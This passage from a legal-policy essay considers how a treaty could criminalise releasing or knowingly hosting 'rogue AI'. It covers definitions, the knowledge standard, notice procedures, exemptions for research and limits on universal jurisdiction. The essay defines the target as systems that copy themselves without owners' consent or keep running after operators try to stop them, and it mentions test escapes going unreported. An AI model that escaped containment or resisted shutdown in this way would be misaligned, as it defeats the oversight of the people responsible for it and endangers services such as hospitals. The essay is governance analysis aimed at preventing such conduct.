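An older proposal relies directly on universal jurisdiction. In *Cyber-Apocalypse Now* (2010), the lawyer Kelly Gable argued that weaknesses in the internet's basic protocols make cyber-terrorism too hard to prevent, so governments should try to deter it by letting any state prosecute. Deterrence depends on a realistic chance of being caught and tried, which universal jurisdiction has seldom provided. The proposal also faces the objection, raised by the judges in *Yousef*, that states have never agreed on what terrorism is. Even if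 it succeeded, it would cover people who use an AI agent as a weapon, who are already the easiest to prosecute.

### Choices for a drafter

An offence aimed at rogue AI would be better if, like the laws against financing terrorism, it made assistance a crime in its own right. Someone who hosts the AI could then be guilty even if its operator was only careless.

The treaty would first have to define the dangerous system. "An AI outside human control" is too vague, since it could describe a faulty trading program or a forgotten chatbot. A better definition would use facts a court can check. It might cover a system that either copies itself to computers without their owners' permission or keeps working after its operator has tried to stop it, if it has also caused or is likely to cause death or serious damage to essential services.

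Releasing such a system is the most obvious conduct to punish, but the offence would need to define "releasing" narrowly. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a broad ban would make every open release a potential crime. The offence could cover only people who start a system knowing that it is likely to spread in this way and that they can't stop it.

A host would commit a crime by knowingly keeping the system running after a proper warning. The same rule could apply to a payments company or any other enabler able to cut the system off.

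The offence of refusing to shut down a rogue AI would apply to anyone with the practical power to stop it. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes a similar idea for military AI from Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. Under the "last clear chance" principle he suggested, the person who gives final approval for an action could be accountable for the results. Nobody approves an action that an agent takes on its own, but someone may still have the last chance to stop it.

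The mental element determines how many people the offence would catch. Requiring an intention to cause harm would leave the present gap open, while punishing negligence would expose ordinary engineers to arrest abroad for mistakes. Recklessness lies between these, but it would lead some developers to test their models less for dangerous behaviour. They often publish their test results, and a prosecutor could use them to prove that the developers knew the risk. Knowledge is therefore the safest standard for a crime that any member may try.

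National law can deal with careless AI companies through civil liability, which lets a court order compensation without deciding whether anyone deserves prison. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

If the crime depends on knowledge, notice becomes the most important part of the text. Warnings can easily go astray, as OpenAI's did at Services Australia. The Budapest Convention already requires each member to keep a contact point open day and night, and warnings could go through these offices. A notice should identify the server, include evidence of the harm and set a deadline. EU law offers a strict model, since a hosting company must remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order, even one from another member state.

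A false notice could shut down a competitor, or a hospital that shares the same server. The treaty could guard against this by letting only public authorities send binding notices. It could also protect hosts that shut a system down in good faith, and give hosts that doubt the evidence a quick way to challenge it.

Suppose the careless operator's agent from the earlier example is disabling hospitals, and the national contact point in a hosting company's country sends the company the server's address, the logs and a six-hour deadline. The company's director reads the notice and decides to keep serving the customer. The director is guilty of this offence, even though the operator may not be. If the director then moves to another member state, that state must extradite or prosecute the director.

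Researchers need protection because they deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. A treaty could exempt tests in a contained environment, as long as the tester takes reasonable steps to keep the system inside and reports any escape promptly. Article IX in both superintelligence drafts requires a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, but it doesn't protect people who report their own mistakes from punishment, so an engineer who notices an escape has a reason to keep quiet. The drafts give whistleblowers stronger protection, including asylum for them and their families.

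The last choice is whom to trust with the power to prosecute. Scher and colleagues would require the United States and China to agree before any challenge inspection, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Universal jurisdiction would give neither country such a veto. Chinese police could arrest an American engineer at an airport over a system that Washington had approved, and American police could do the same to a Chinese engineer. Belgium and Spain gave up most of their universal jurisdiction powers under much less pressure than such arrests would cause.

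A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring that a senior prosecutor consent to each case and that states with closer links to it be offered it first. It could also let the courts of other members act only after a host or operator had ignored a valid notice, so that they would judge only the refusal, not the company's whole safety record. These limits would narrow the offence, but without them the countries with the most important AI companies would probably not join.

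Countries that never joined could still shelter operators and hosts. Members could arrest those people if they travelled, refuse to do business with their companies and restrict their supply of chips.
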